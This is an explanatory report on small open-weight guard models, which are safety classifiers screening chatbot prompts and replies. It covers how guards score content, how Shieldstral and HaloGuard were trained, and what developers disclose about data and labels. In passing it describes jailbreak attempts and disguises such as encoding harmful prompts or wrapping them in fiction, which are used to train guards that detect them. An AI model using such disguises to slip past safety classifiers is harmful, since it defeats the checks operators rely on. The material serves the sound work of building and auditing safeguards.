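# Provenance and reproducibility of small open-source guard models

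## What is a guard model, and what does it mean to know where it came from?

A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts, replies or other content as allowed or not allowed under a safety policy. Developers add one to a chatbot or other application that runs on a large language model. It can check what the user sends before the main model processes it, and what the main model writes before the user sees it. The guard is a separate model, usually much smaller than the one it protects, and many guards can be downloaded free in minutes from Hugging Face, a public host of model files. Knowing where a guard came from means knowing who decided what counts as harmful, which examples it learned from, and whether today's file is the one somebody tested last year. Finding this out takes longer than downloading the file, and for many guards it is impossible.

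### From prompt to verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presented Meta's first guard of this type. In its example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. To check the question, the application inserts it into a fixed text called the prompt template. The template states the task (check the user's message), lists numbered harm categories with descriptions, quotes the conversation and specifies the form of the answer, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the next. Llama Guard then continues this text as any language model would, and the continuation is "safe". To check the chatbot's reply, the application runs the same model again with the task reworded to cover the agent's message. This time the output is "unsafe" and the code O3, which stands for criminal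 planning. The application may then block the reply, replace it with a refusal or only log the event.

The one-word verdict comes from a number. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the probability of "unsafe" in first position serves as a score between 0 and 1. The operator flags everything above some cut-off, the threshold. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, make this step explicit. Their guard takes a yes/no question about a piece of content, such as whether it promotes violence, and computes a raw score *z* for each of the two possible answers. The safety score is

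s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

and the guard flags the content when *s* exceeds 0.5. Only the difference between the two raw scores matters, so a threshold of 0.5 amounts to asking which answer is more probable. A cautious operator could set 0.3 and catch more harmful content, at the price of more false alarms.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a guard checks 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

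| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items the guard flags, here 80/100 = 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, 45/900 = 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 80/125 = 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71. Most papers on guards report F1 first.

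Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table, so they don't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless traffic. Precision and F1 use both rows, so they change with the mix. If the same guard is run on 10,000 prompts that include the same 100 harmful ones, a false-positive rate of 0.05 produces 495 false alarms instead of 45. Precision drops to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24.

Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, tested a 66-million-parameter guard on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. It had a recall of 0.77, a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a precision of 0.99, so they conclude that almost nothing it blocks is harmless. That holds for this test set, where about nine-tenths of the prompts are harmful, but in traffic where one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the same recall and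 false-positive rate give a precision of about 7%.

### Encoders, generative guards and policy readers

The smallest guards are encoder classifiers. An encoder processes the whole text in one pass and outputs a label through a small final layer, without generating text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in versions of 22 and 86 million parameters, needs no prompt template and labels a text "benign" or "malicious". It is meant to detect only attacks on the main model, such as instructions to ignore its safety rules, and not other kinds of harm. According to the model card of its predecessor, *Prompt Guard 86M*, the 86 million in the name excludes another 192 million parameters that encode the vocabulary.

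Encoders can also do general moderation. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters that averages an F1 of 82.9 out of 100 across public test sets. A guard with about 3 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before each verdict scores 82.5 on the same tests. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports a similarly close result on one set of prompts, 80.2 against 81.5 for the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, but larger models still score higher on chatbot replies and multilingual text.

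Generative guards with a fixed taxonomy (a set list of harm categories) are language models fine-tuned to write a verdict. Examples include Llama Guard, WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They mostly have between half a billion and 12 billion parameters. A guard's size is a poor guide to its quality. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 downloadable guards of all types on 79,331 prompts. Recall ranged from 0.16 to 0.84, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was a negligible 0.21. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the best recall.

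Policy-reading guards take the policy as text at the time of use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how this differs from ordinary training. A traditional classifier is not given the policy. Annotators apply the policy to thousands of examples, and the classifier infers the boundary from their labels, so a new policy requires new labels and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which has versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters, the developer of a gaming forum can write a rule about posts on cheating and use it the same day. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning about every item is slow. In its own systems, it uses small classifiers to select content for the slower check. Smaller policy-reading guards have since been released, including Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, and the NVIDIA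 guard described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), with 4 billion.

The last two types are harder to separate than their names suggest. Llama Guard's categories are in its template, where a user can rewrite them. Inan and colleagues did so for OpenAI's moderation test set, and a summary measure of precision and recall over all thresholds rose from 0.837 to 0.847, then to 0.872 when they added a few examples per category. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard, by contrast, accepts a policy as context but keeps to its own taxonomy. The fact that a guard accepts a policy as input is therefore weak evidence that the policy determines its verdicts.

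### A short history

Automated moderation of this kind became a standard service in 2017, when Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, opened Perspective API, a free online classifier that scored comments for toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Only Jigsaw had the model, and it retrained it without version numbers or a changelog. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Unlike Perspective API, Llama Guard, released in December 2023, came as a file that users could keep. It was built on a general language model and treated prompts and replies as separate tasks. WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma followed in 2024, and gpt-oss-safeguard in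 October 2025. The guards of 2026 tend to be either encoders small enough for a phone or an ordinary processor, or compact models that take a written policy as input and also handle images.

### The parts of a release and their provenance

When users download a guard model, the provider cannot silently retrain their copy, as it could if the model ran on its own server. But the downloaded file alone is not enough to identify the guard, because a guard consists of more than its weights.

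| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The general model from which training starts | Llama 2 7B, for Llama Guard |
| Corpus | The training texts | Prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, with replies from an internal Llama model |
| Labels | The verdicts attached to those texts | 13,997 prompt-and-reply pairs, judged by Meta's in-house red team |
| Code and settings | The program and numbers that govern training | 500 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
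| Weights | The trained parameters | The files that Meta released |
| Prompt template | The text around the content | Task, categories, conversation, answer format |
| Threshold | The score at which the guard flags | 0.5, for Shieldstral |
| Compressed copies | Versions with coarser numbers, for cheaper hardware | An 8-bit copy of a half-billion-parameter guard |

The lower rows list technical details that change verdicts. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", so anyone using it has to decide whether that label counts as a flag. When Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe, the model's recall was 84% and it ranked first of 14. Counting it as safe lowered recall on the same outputs to 47%, which would have put the model tenth. Compression has a smaller effect. Cruz Filho and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.503 for their half-billion-parameter guard at full precision and 0.467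 for its 8-bit copy, and they treat the two as different artifacts.

For a guard model that reads a policy, the template includes that policy, and results can differ widely. Harsh and colleagues report an F1 of 0.38 for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, while Calvi and colleagues report an average of 0.85 at its highest reasoning setting. The test sets differ, and the policy texts may differ too, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

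A model's provenance is the record of its origin (its base model, data, labels, code and settings) and of every later change, including changes to the template, the threshold and the compressed copies. Most guards have some of this record. The model card of Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* describes the training data in general terms, as a mix of open datasets, synthetic attacks and material from red-teaming, but doesn't provide the data itself. Meta released the model in 2024, but its Hugging Face record gives November 2025 as the date of the last modification. The record also includes a revision hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository. Users can compare hashes to check whether two downloads come from the same state, but they can't tell from the hash and the date alone whether Meta changed the weights or corrected a typo in the description.

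A model has open weights if people can download its trained parameters. It is open source, loosely, if they also get the code, enough information about the data and the legal freedom to study, change and rebuild the model. Meta calls Llama Prompt Guard 2 an open-source tool, but it asks for a full legal name and date of birth on the download page for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* and applies the Llama 4 Community License, so "open weights" is the safer description.

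### Three levels of reproducibility

People who call a guard model reproducible can mean different things. Verdict reproducibility means the released model gives the same answer to the same input on another machine. Behavioural reproducibility means retraining from the released materials produces a model that makes the same decisions as the original on nearly all inputs. Exact reproducibility means retraining produces bit-for-bit identical weights.

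Llama Guard can have verdict reproducibility without behavioural reproducibility. Anyone with the weights and the template can put the tiger question to it again and compare answers. But Inan and colleagues announced the release of only the weights, not the 13,997 labelled pairs, so outsiders have no data to retrain on. NVIDIA's guard is an intermediate case. Singh and colleagues release the weights, training data and the pipeline that generated the synthetic part, but say that licences and privacy rules prevent them from releasing some of the data. A guard retrained on the released data might or might not make almost the same decisions as the original, and the only way to find out is to train one.

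LeanGuard can have verdict reproducibility without exact reproducibility. It answers in a single pass with no random choices, and its code, weights, and corpus of 127,465 examples are public. Na trained it three times, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random generator during training. The three runs scored 82.90 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26, but each produced different weights. A user who repeats the training with a new seed should expect a nearly identical score and another different set of weights.

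Those close scores do not prove behavioural reproducibility. Two guards that are each right on 90% of items could disagree on none of them, if they make the same mistakes, or on as many as 20%, if their mistakes never overlap. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, studied this disagreement in toxicity classifiers with similar average accuracy. For about 30% of texts, the verdict could change with the random seed alone, including some texts on which the human annotators had agreed unanimously. That figure counts a text if any of the retrained models disagreed on it, so two models picked at random would disagree less often. Still, a claim that a rebuilt guard behaves like the original needs an item-by-item comparison of their verdicts.

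Verdict reproducibility is the least demanding of the three, but it can still fail. Some guards generate a chain of reasoning before the verdict, with words chosen partly at random. When Na had such a guard regenerate its reasoning, the majority verdict changed on about 5% of inputs. An operator can remove this source of variation by always taking the most probable next token, if the release documents the setting.

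## How is a small guard model built?

To build a small guard, developers take a general language model, assemble labelled examples and train the model to reproduce the labels. Most of the effort goes into the examples. Two guards from the summer of 2026 illustrate the process well because their developers describe it in more detail than most. Mistral AI released Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters, in August. Astroware presented HaloGuard in July, in sizes of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, with the technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin, 2026). Both companies released their weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Neither published its training data, so anyone rebuilding either guard would have to work from the descriptions.

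### The base model and the training task

Shieldstral starts from Ministral 3B, a general model from the same company, which also accepts images. HaloGuard starts from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Anyone can download these base models, so the first step is easy to repeat.

Every Shieldstral training example has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes/no question that expresses the policy, and the document to judge. The correct answer is one word. For each example, the training program computes a loss,

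L = −log p(correct answer),

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to that answer, and then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. When the guard is in use, the raw scores for "yes" and "no" become the safety score *s* described earlier.

HaloGuard learns to write a verdict and a harm category, so its answer has several tokens, y₁ to y_T. Its loss adds up the same quantity over all of them, given the prompt *x*:

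L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

### Converting public datasets into one format

Some public safety datasets mark texts only as safe or unsafe, while others use long lists of harm categories. For each dataset, Mistral's researchers wrote a conversion program by hand, which they call a processor. It turns the dataset's labels into answers to yes/no questions and adds an instruction about strictness. Jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules) get a strict instruction, hate speech a moderate one, and data on the quality of chatbot replies a lenient one. A language model paraphrases the instructions, and the program picks a wording at random for each example so the guard doesn't depend on one phrasing.

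A single text produces several examples. For a message that promotes violence against children, the answer is "yes" to three questions: whether it is unsafe, whether it promotes violence, and whether it promotes violence toward children. The program also pairs the message with questions about harms it doesn't contain, which have the answer "no". Any text lacks more harms than it contains, so "no" answers would dominate. To balance the answers, the researchers duplicate each "yes" example *k* times with new wording. Each of the 45.2 million samples from open datasets is therefore a combination of a question and a text, and the number of different texts must be much smaller. *Shieldstral* gives neither that number nor the value of *k*.

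To repeat this step, an outsider would need the list of datasets with their versions, the processors, and the full set of question wordings. Mistral provides only examples of the wordings. The report's main text and appendices list the 16 benchmarks used to test the guard but none of the datasets used to train it. Mistral AI's release announcement, *Introducing Shieldstral*, mentions only "real and synthetic data", and the model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, doesn't list the datasets either.

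### Removing labels that a second model rejects

Many public datasets contain wrong labels. Mistral's researchers relabelled the data with a language model and removed every sample where the new labels differed from the original ones, both on safe versus unsafe and on the individual categories.

Suppose the dataset's labels are right 90% of the time, the filtering model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 76.5% of the samples and both are wrong on 1.5%, so the filter keeps 78% of the data, and about 98% of the labels it keeps are right. But about 61% of the samples it removes also had correct labels. The filtering model misjudged those texts, which are probably harder than average. In practice the errors aren't independent, and the filter keeps wrong labels when the annotators and the model make the same mistake.

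A label stays in the dataset only if the filtering model agrees with it, although the model doesn't supply labels as a teacher model does in distillation. Repeating this step therefore requires the model's name and version, its prompt and, ideally, the list of removed samples. Mistral AI discloses only that it used an open-source model, and it doesn't report how many samples the filter removed. It acknowledges on the model card that some label noise remains.

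### Rewriting safe text to break one policy and not another

A guard trained only on public data can learn to detect unsafe content in general without learning which policy the content breaks, a serious weakness in a guard that takes a policy as input. Mistral addressed this with 4.4 million synthetic samples, built as contrastive pairs.

The researchers first arranged 73 detailed harm categories under 11 broad ones. They then gave a language model a safe text, a target category and a closely related "sibling" category. The model had to rewrite the text so that it violated the target category's policy but not the sibling's, and write one question about each category. One rewritten message praises a plan to set a building on fire while people are asleep. It is a "yes" example when paired with a question about physical violence and a "no" example when paired with the question about the sibling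 category. Because the text is identical in both, the guard can get both answers right only by using the question. A program also adds "yes" examples for the broader categories above the target, without further rewriting.

Mistral tested the effect on a validation set with a separately designed list of categories. Without safety training, the base model flagged nothing. After training on public data alone, its recall was 46.0% and its precision 90.8%, for an F1 of 61.1. Adding the synthetic pairs raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 75.9%, for an F1 of 84.4. The same language models had generated both the validation set and the training pairs, so part of the gain could come from familiarity with their writing. The finished guard scored 91.3 on a test set generated by other models, which suggests that it also works on text from models it wasn't trained on, but Mistral doesn't report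 a score on that set for a version trained without the pairs.

Mistral discloses more about this step than about the previous two. An appendix to *Shieldstral* gives the rewriting prompts and the temperature (0.7), which controls how random the model's word choices are. It doesn't identify the rewriting model or the safe source texts. The report lists all 52 detailed categories of the test set, but not all 73 training categories. Even with the missing details, an outsider would get different texts, because a model run at that temperature writes something new each time. Training on the same data would require the generated texts themselves.

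A language model can't rewrite images, so for most of the 4.5 million multimodal samples, the researchers varied the question instead. A language model wrote about 2,000 questions covering 14 visual categories. Roughly 30% of the questions were inverted, such as whether an image is safe from violence. Harmless images came from ordinary photo collections. The researchers used a second model, which scores how well an image fits a question, to remove suspected errors. They set a stricter cut-off for the plentiful "no" examples, but Mistral doesn't give either value.

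### Writing the policy first

Astroware worked in the opposite order, writing the policy first and then generating the data from it. The method follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025, whose weights are not public. The policy, or constitution, has 46 parts, which divide into 2,940 subcategories. Of the 46 parts, 29 describe harms and 17 describe ordinary topics such as cooking or programming.

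Each subcategory is a short specification. The entry on choosing fuel for arson includes a description, words that appear in both harmful and innocent requests ("accelerant", "ignition point"), and the innocent uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with harmful ones, such as analysing a fire investigation report. It also lists the forms that prompts should take, such as a direct request or role-play.

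A language model turns these entries into counterfactual pairs, each with a harmful prompt and a harmless one that share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The code sample on the card for the smaller model, Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, shows a typical contrast. One user asks how to make chlorine gas to hurt people at the office, and another asks, for a history class, what inspectors found about chlorine gas in Syria. A guard that reacts only to the words "chlorine gas" gets one of them wrong. HaloGuard's pairs teach the guard a single policy with fewer false alarms by changing the intent within a topic, whereas Shieldstral's teach it to apply a given policy by changing the question about a fixed text. The researchers made the harmless prompts realistic by building them around real statutes, court cases and incidents, viewed from one of nine angles, such as law, history or journalism.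 A check of these references found errors in about 3%.

Synthetic prompts also tend to be too tidy, so the generator imitates the tone and length of existing prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists the sources of those existing prompts, including WildGuard's data (49,550 records) and the training part of NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 (30,006). The list is more informative than anything Mistral provides, but it attributes almost 21,000 records to XSTest, a public test with only 450 prompts. Most of those records must be variants, and Astroware doesn't explain who or what wrote them.

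The researchers then disguised many prompts, for instance by encoding them or putting them in a fictional story. They applied the same disguises to harmful and harmless prompts so that a disguise alone wouldn't signal harm. The final corpus has 1,259,451 records, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to harmful, and 17% are ordinary.

Astroware doesn't report results for a guard trained without the pairs, so their contribution is unknown. An outsider would need the constitution, the generation prompts, and the names of the models that wrote and checked the English text to measure it, but Astroware published none of these in full. In the report's conclusion, Astroware invites others to "inspect the constitution, rerun the pipeline", but the report includes complete entries for only two of the 2,940 subcategories, plus a table of examples. The model cards provide the weights,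 the prompt template and the names of the 29 harm categories, but not the corpus. On the card for an earlier guard, *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, Astroware describes its constitutional dataset as "proprietary".

### Translating the corpus

Astroware first translated only the harmful prompts. The resulting guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware therefore translated both halves of each pair into 46 languages, using several outside models. The table shows which model handled which languages, the share of harmful records in each group, and the false-positive rate of the 0.8-billion-parameter guard in Astroware's multilingual test.

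| Language group | Languages | Translating model | Harmful records | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 3 | Qwen 397B | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Indic | 8 | Qwen 397B | 28.7% | 68.5% |
| Arabic script | 3 | GPT-OSS-120B | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| European, Turkish, Hebrew | 19 | Grok 4.20 | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| Southeast Asian | 6 | Grok 4.20 | 30.1% | 62.7% |
| African | 7 | Qwen Max | 36.1% | not reported |

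Translation models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text, and the refusal can end up in the corpus in place of the translation. The researchers discovered this when they found a Swahili refusal that had passed an English keyword check. They now convert each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compare it with 16 typical refusals, and drop it if the similarity exceeds 0.72. In their tests, refusals scored 0.85 to 0.95 and real translations scored 0.40 to 0.61. Another filter removes outputs that repeat themselves. For harmful prompts, another model checks whether the translation keeps the original intent. In an Amharic trial, this check rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found to be accurate, so the researchers switched it off for Amharic and some other African languages.

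The false-positive rates in the table are poor for a method meant to stop the guard from reacting to a prompt's script. In the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, the guard flags about two-thirds of harmless prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to thin coverage and describes these two groups as having the smallest shares of harmful records, but its own figures show three other groups with smaller shares and far fewer false alarms. The explanation may be left over from an earlier test, because the larger model's card, Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, gives the same reason for the opposite failure in these languages, with few false alarms and many missed harms. The cause of the false alarms is still unknown, and outsiders can't look for it without the corpus.

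### Splitting the data by concept

Developers hold back part of their data to test the model. If they split a corpus of pairs at random, the harmful chlorine prompt could land in the training part and its harmless counterpart, or its Hindi translation, in the test part. The test would then partly measure whether the guard memorized the topic. Astroware therefore groups all records that come from one idea (the prompt, its counterpart, the disguised versions and all translations) and assigns the whole group to one part. It uses a fixed formula, so the same list of records and the same seed always produce the same split, but outsiders have neither the list nor the seed.

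Mistral safeguarded its test of new policies differently, by designing a second list of categories and generating the test set with different language models and starting texts. No detailed category in the test exactly matches one in training.

### Training the model

Mistral used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them. A layer's parameters form a matrix *W*, and LoRA replaces it with

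W′ = W + BA,

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* is 3,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 3,000, so training has to find only 96,000. Mistral also trained all the parameters for comparison. On the new policies this gave an F1 of 83.9, against 84.4 with LoRA, and on Aegis 2.0, a public benchmark, 87.8 against 87.1. The choice of method hardly matters here, but the settings might, and *Shieldstral* omits the rank, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data.

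Astroware gives more settings. It trained both guards for three passes on two H100 graphics processors, which took 8 hours for the small one and 31 for the large one. Someone with the corpus could repeat this at modest cost, though they would have to guess the learning rate.

### Merging three checkpoints

Mistral didn't release either of the guards it trained. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's parameters, and Shieldstral is a blend of three: one trained on public and generated data (weight 0.6), one trained on public data only (0.3), and Ministral 3B Instruct, the general chat version of the base model (0.1). The blending needs no further training. It uses spherical linear interpolation, which combines two sets of parameters *a* and *b* as

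slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) · a + sin(tθ) · b] / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between them and *t* is the weight of *b*. For a small angle, which is typical of models trained from the same base, the result is close to the ordinary weighted average (1 − t)a + tb.

The formula blends two models at a time, so blending three takes two steps. Blending the first two checkpoints with *t* = 1/3 and then adding the chat model with *t* = 0.1 gives the stated weights. Other orders can give the same weights but produce slightly different models, and Mistral doesn't state which order it used. The order probably has little effect on verdicts, but without knowing it, even someone who had all three checkpoints couldn't reproduce the model exactly.

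The blend improved the scores on Mistral's validation data (all figures in per cent).

| Model | F1, Aegis 2.0 | Precision, new policies | Recall, new policies | F1, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 88.5 | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Public and generated data | 87.1 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| The same, with 0.1 chat model | 87.4 | 75.9 | 95.7 | 84.6 |
| Final blend (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 88.0 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

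Mistral concludes that the two kinds of data teach complementary skills. That may be true, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model trained on both kinds flags too much, and blending in a model that flags less corrects this. Raising the threshold above 0.5 would also trade recall for precision, without a merge. Mistral doesn't report that comparison, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain on new policies required merging.

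### Gaps in HaloGuard's own record

A long technical report can still leave basic facts unsettled. In several places, *HaloGuard 1.0* conflicts with itself or with the model cards.

| Detail | Technical report | Model cards |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | "exact emitted format to confirm" | Two lines, with verdict and category |
| Training method, 0.8B | All parameters | LoRA |
| Threshold, 0.8B | A separate one for each label | 0.65 on its own card, 0.50 on the 4B card |
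| Training sequences, 0.8B | 703,815 in the text, 452,180 in a table | Not given |
| False-positive rate, 4B | 3.5% in the abstract, 4.7% in the results | 4.7% |

The first gap is harmless because the cards include working code that shows the format. The conflicting sequence counts matter more to anyone repeating the training. Astroware's batch settings imply 128 sequences per update, so three passes would take about 16,500 updates by one count and 10,600 by the other. The two thresholds are a problem even for people who only want to use the guard, because the cards report the same scores for both. Astroware noticed the conflicting false-positive rates, and the 4B card still has a note to check against internal logs "before publishing externally".

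The report describes every record in the corpus as carrying the information needed to trace it, including the type of disguise applied. But according to a caption, the final export doesn't keep the disguise tags, so Astroware had to count disguised prompts in an earlier pool. In *Contamination safe continual learning for AI guard models*, a funding request on the platform Manifund, a co-author proposes a successor project in which every item keeps a record of its source, its transformations and any use in training.

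### What the finished weights no longer show

Anyone can subtract the public base model's weights from a released guard's and see how far each parameter moved. The difference is the combined effect of every decision made in building the guard, and the effects of individual decisions can't be separated.

Outsiders can't see which rows were filtered out of a guard's training data. If a guard flags harmless jokes about men, the data may have had no such jokes, or it may have had thousands labeled "safe" that the filtering model removed. The guard's verdicts would look the same in both cases, but the first fault calls for more data and the second for a different filter. Astroware keeps rejected and rewritten prompts in internal logs, which may contain the answer for its guard but aren't public.

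The wording of the generation prompts also can't be recovered from the weights. Astroware instructed its generator to treat a perpetrator's request as harmful even when the user presents it as fiction or history. That instruction probably affects how HaloGuard handles requests from crime novelists. A user with only the weights could discover this tendency by testing, but couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

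Developers can easily fail to record the exact version of a generator, even when they try. "Grok 4.20" and "Qwen Max" are names of commercial services whose owners can update or withdraw the underlying models. Astroware gives no dates or version identifiers for either, so repeating the translation later with models of the same names could produce different text.

Merge weights can't be recovered from the merged model, because many combinations of checkpoints and proportions produce the same parameters. Mistral published its three merge weights, but only one of the three models they apply to, the chat model, is public.

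## What do developers disclose, and why do they withhold the rest?

Nobody can recover the training data from a finished guard model, so outsiders know only what its developer publishes. Two standards list what a full release should contain. One is the Open Source AI Definition, from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The other, *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), sorts releases into three classes by completeness. Both cover AI models in general, and neither fits guards perfectly.

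### Two standards for an open release

To meet the Definition, a developer must publish the model's parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This information must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how it was labelled and filtered. It must also list every dataset that is public or available from a third party, with directions for finding each one.

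The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes, and developers don't have to publish all of them. They must share data that anyone may copy and pass on. For data that people can only view online or must get from its owner, perhaps for a fee, they must explain where to find it. They must describe unshareable data, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

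Critics of this exception argue that nobody can fully reproduce a system, or check its security, without all the data. The Initiative replies that laws often permit training on data but restrict sharing it, so a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It adds that people who modify a trained model mostly need the code and the parameters. Whether those are enough for a guard depends on the task. An operator whose guard flags harmless jokes can train it further on new examples without seeing the original data, but needs that data to find out whether it lacked jokes or labelled them wrongly.

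The Initiative also points out that even a system's creators struggle to repeat its training. This is less true of small guards. When Na retrained LeanGuard with different seeds, its average score hardly changed.

The Model Openness Framework has 17 components. Its three classes run from Class III, the least demanding, to Class I, the most demanding, and each includes everything in the class below. A checklist that volunteers wrote for the Open Source Initiative maps the same components onto the Open Source AI Definition, so readers can compare the two.

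| Component | Open Source AI Definition | Lowest framework class that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and final parameters | Required | III |
| Model card and evaluation results | Optional | III |
| Training and inference code | Required | II |
| Evaluation code and data | Optional | II |
| Code for preparing the data | Required | I |
| Training datasets | Required if legally shareable | I |

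A guard could meet the Definition even if its developers published no test results, and it could reach Class II without the code that filtered its training labels. A Class I release doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the model exactly, either. Generative AI Commons, a Linux Foundation group that promotes the framework, lists "reproduction of a similar model" among the uses of such a release.

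Neither standard treats labels as a separate component. The Definition requires a description of the labelling procedure, and under the framework the labels would come with the datasets in Class I. Labels deserve separate attention for a guard model because they determine what the model classifies as harmful.

No authority checks whether a guard meets the Open Source AI Definition. The Open Source Initiative, which publishes it, says it won't review individual systems, so "open source" on a guard's download page is the developer's own claim. While drafting the Definition, volunteers tested it on 12 general-purpose models. Five passed, including Pythia and OLMo, three would probably have passed with different legal terms, and four failed, including Llama 2 and Mixtral.

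### What guard developers publish

The table compares seven guards. Meta's newest, Llama Guard 4, is a 12-billion-parameter model that classifies text and images, and anyone can download it through Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Its entry is based on NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, the card for the copy that NVIDIA hosts, and the entry for gpt-oss-safeguard is based on OpenAI's announcement. "Not stated" means the card or announcement gives no information on the item.

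| Guard | Weights (licence) | Training data | Labels | Code and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Open | Withheld; 13,997 pairs | Meta's in-house red team | Prompt template |
| Llama Guard 4 | Open (Llama 4 Community) | Described in a phrase | "Human" | Not stated |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Open (Apache 2.0) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Shieldstral | Open (Apache 2.0) | Withheld; public sources not named | Labels of public datasets, filtered by an unnamed model; synthetic labels | Prompts for the rewriting step |
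| HaloGuard | Open (Apache 2.0) | Withheld; some sources named | Set when a model wrote each pair | Sample code for running the guard |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Open | Mostly released | Released with the data | Pipeline for the synthetic data |
| LeanGuard | Open | Released | Released with the data | Released |

All seven guards have open weights, but only two come with most of the material used to build them. Research projects tend to release more of their data. The datasets behind WildGuard and PolyGuard, two general moderation guards, are open enough that Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, could translate them and three other datasets into Chinese and publish the resulting 97,000 samples under Apache 2.0.

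Developers who withhold their data differ in how well they describe it. NVIDIA's card for Llama Guard 4 mentions human-annotated multilingual data, data with several images, and a 3:1 ratio of text-only examples to examples with images. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the previous version's data more fully. Meta took prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness data and had Llama 2 and Llama 3 reply to them. It added human and synthetic data for new categories and languages. To reduce false alarms, it also added harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse. For conversations involving web search, Llama 3 wrote replies based on results from Brave Search. This description explains the approach well, but search results change, so nobody could regenerate the search-based replies exactly, even with Meta's prompts.

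A permissive licence is a poor guide to disclosure. Shieldstral and HaloGuard both use Apache 2.0, which doesn't oblige developers to explain how they made a guard. Apache 2.0 may also be unsuitable for weights. *The Model Openness Framework* classes parameters as data and recommends a data licence, because most permissive software licences don't mention data and their effect on weights is legally unclear. The Linux Foundation (2026) has since released OpenMDW-1.1, a licence designed for AI models, and NVIDIA plans to use it for future Nemotron releases. A better licence clarifies users' rights over what developers release, but doesn't require developers to release more.

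The table also shows how loosely people use the term "open source". Wang and Li's comparison of guards counts Qwen3Guard as open source and Prompt Guard 2 as not, although anyone who accepts the terms can download the weights of either. They call their own system the first fully open-source guardrail platform, yet describe the model it started from only as "a 14B dense base model". In the Fortune article *OpenAI’s new safety tools*, Nolan (2025) reports that OpenAI made "all the code" for gpt-oss-safeguard available, but OpenAI's announcement uses the narrower term "open-weight" and mentions no training code.

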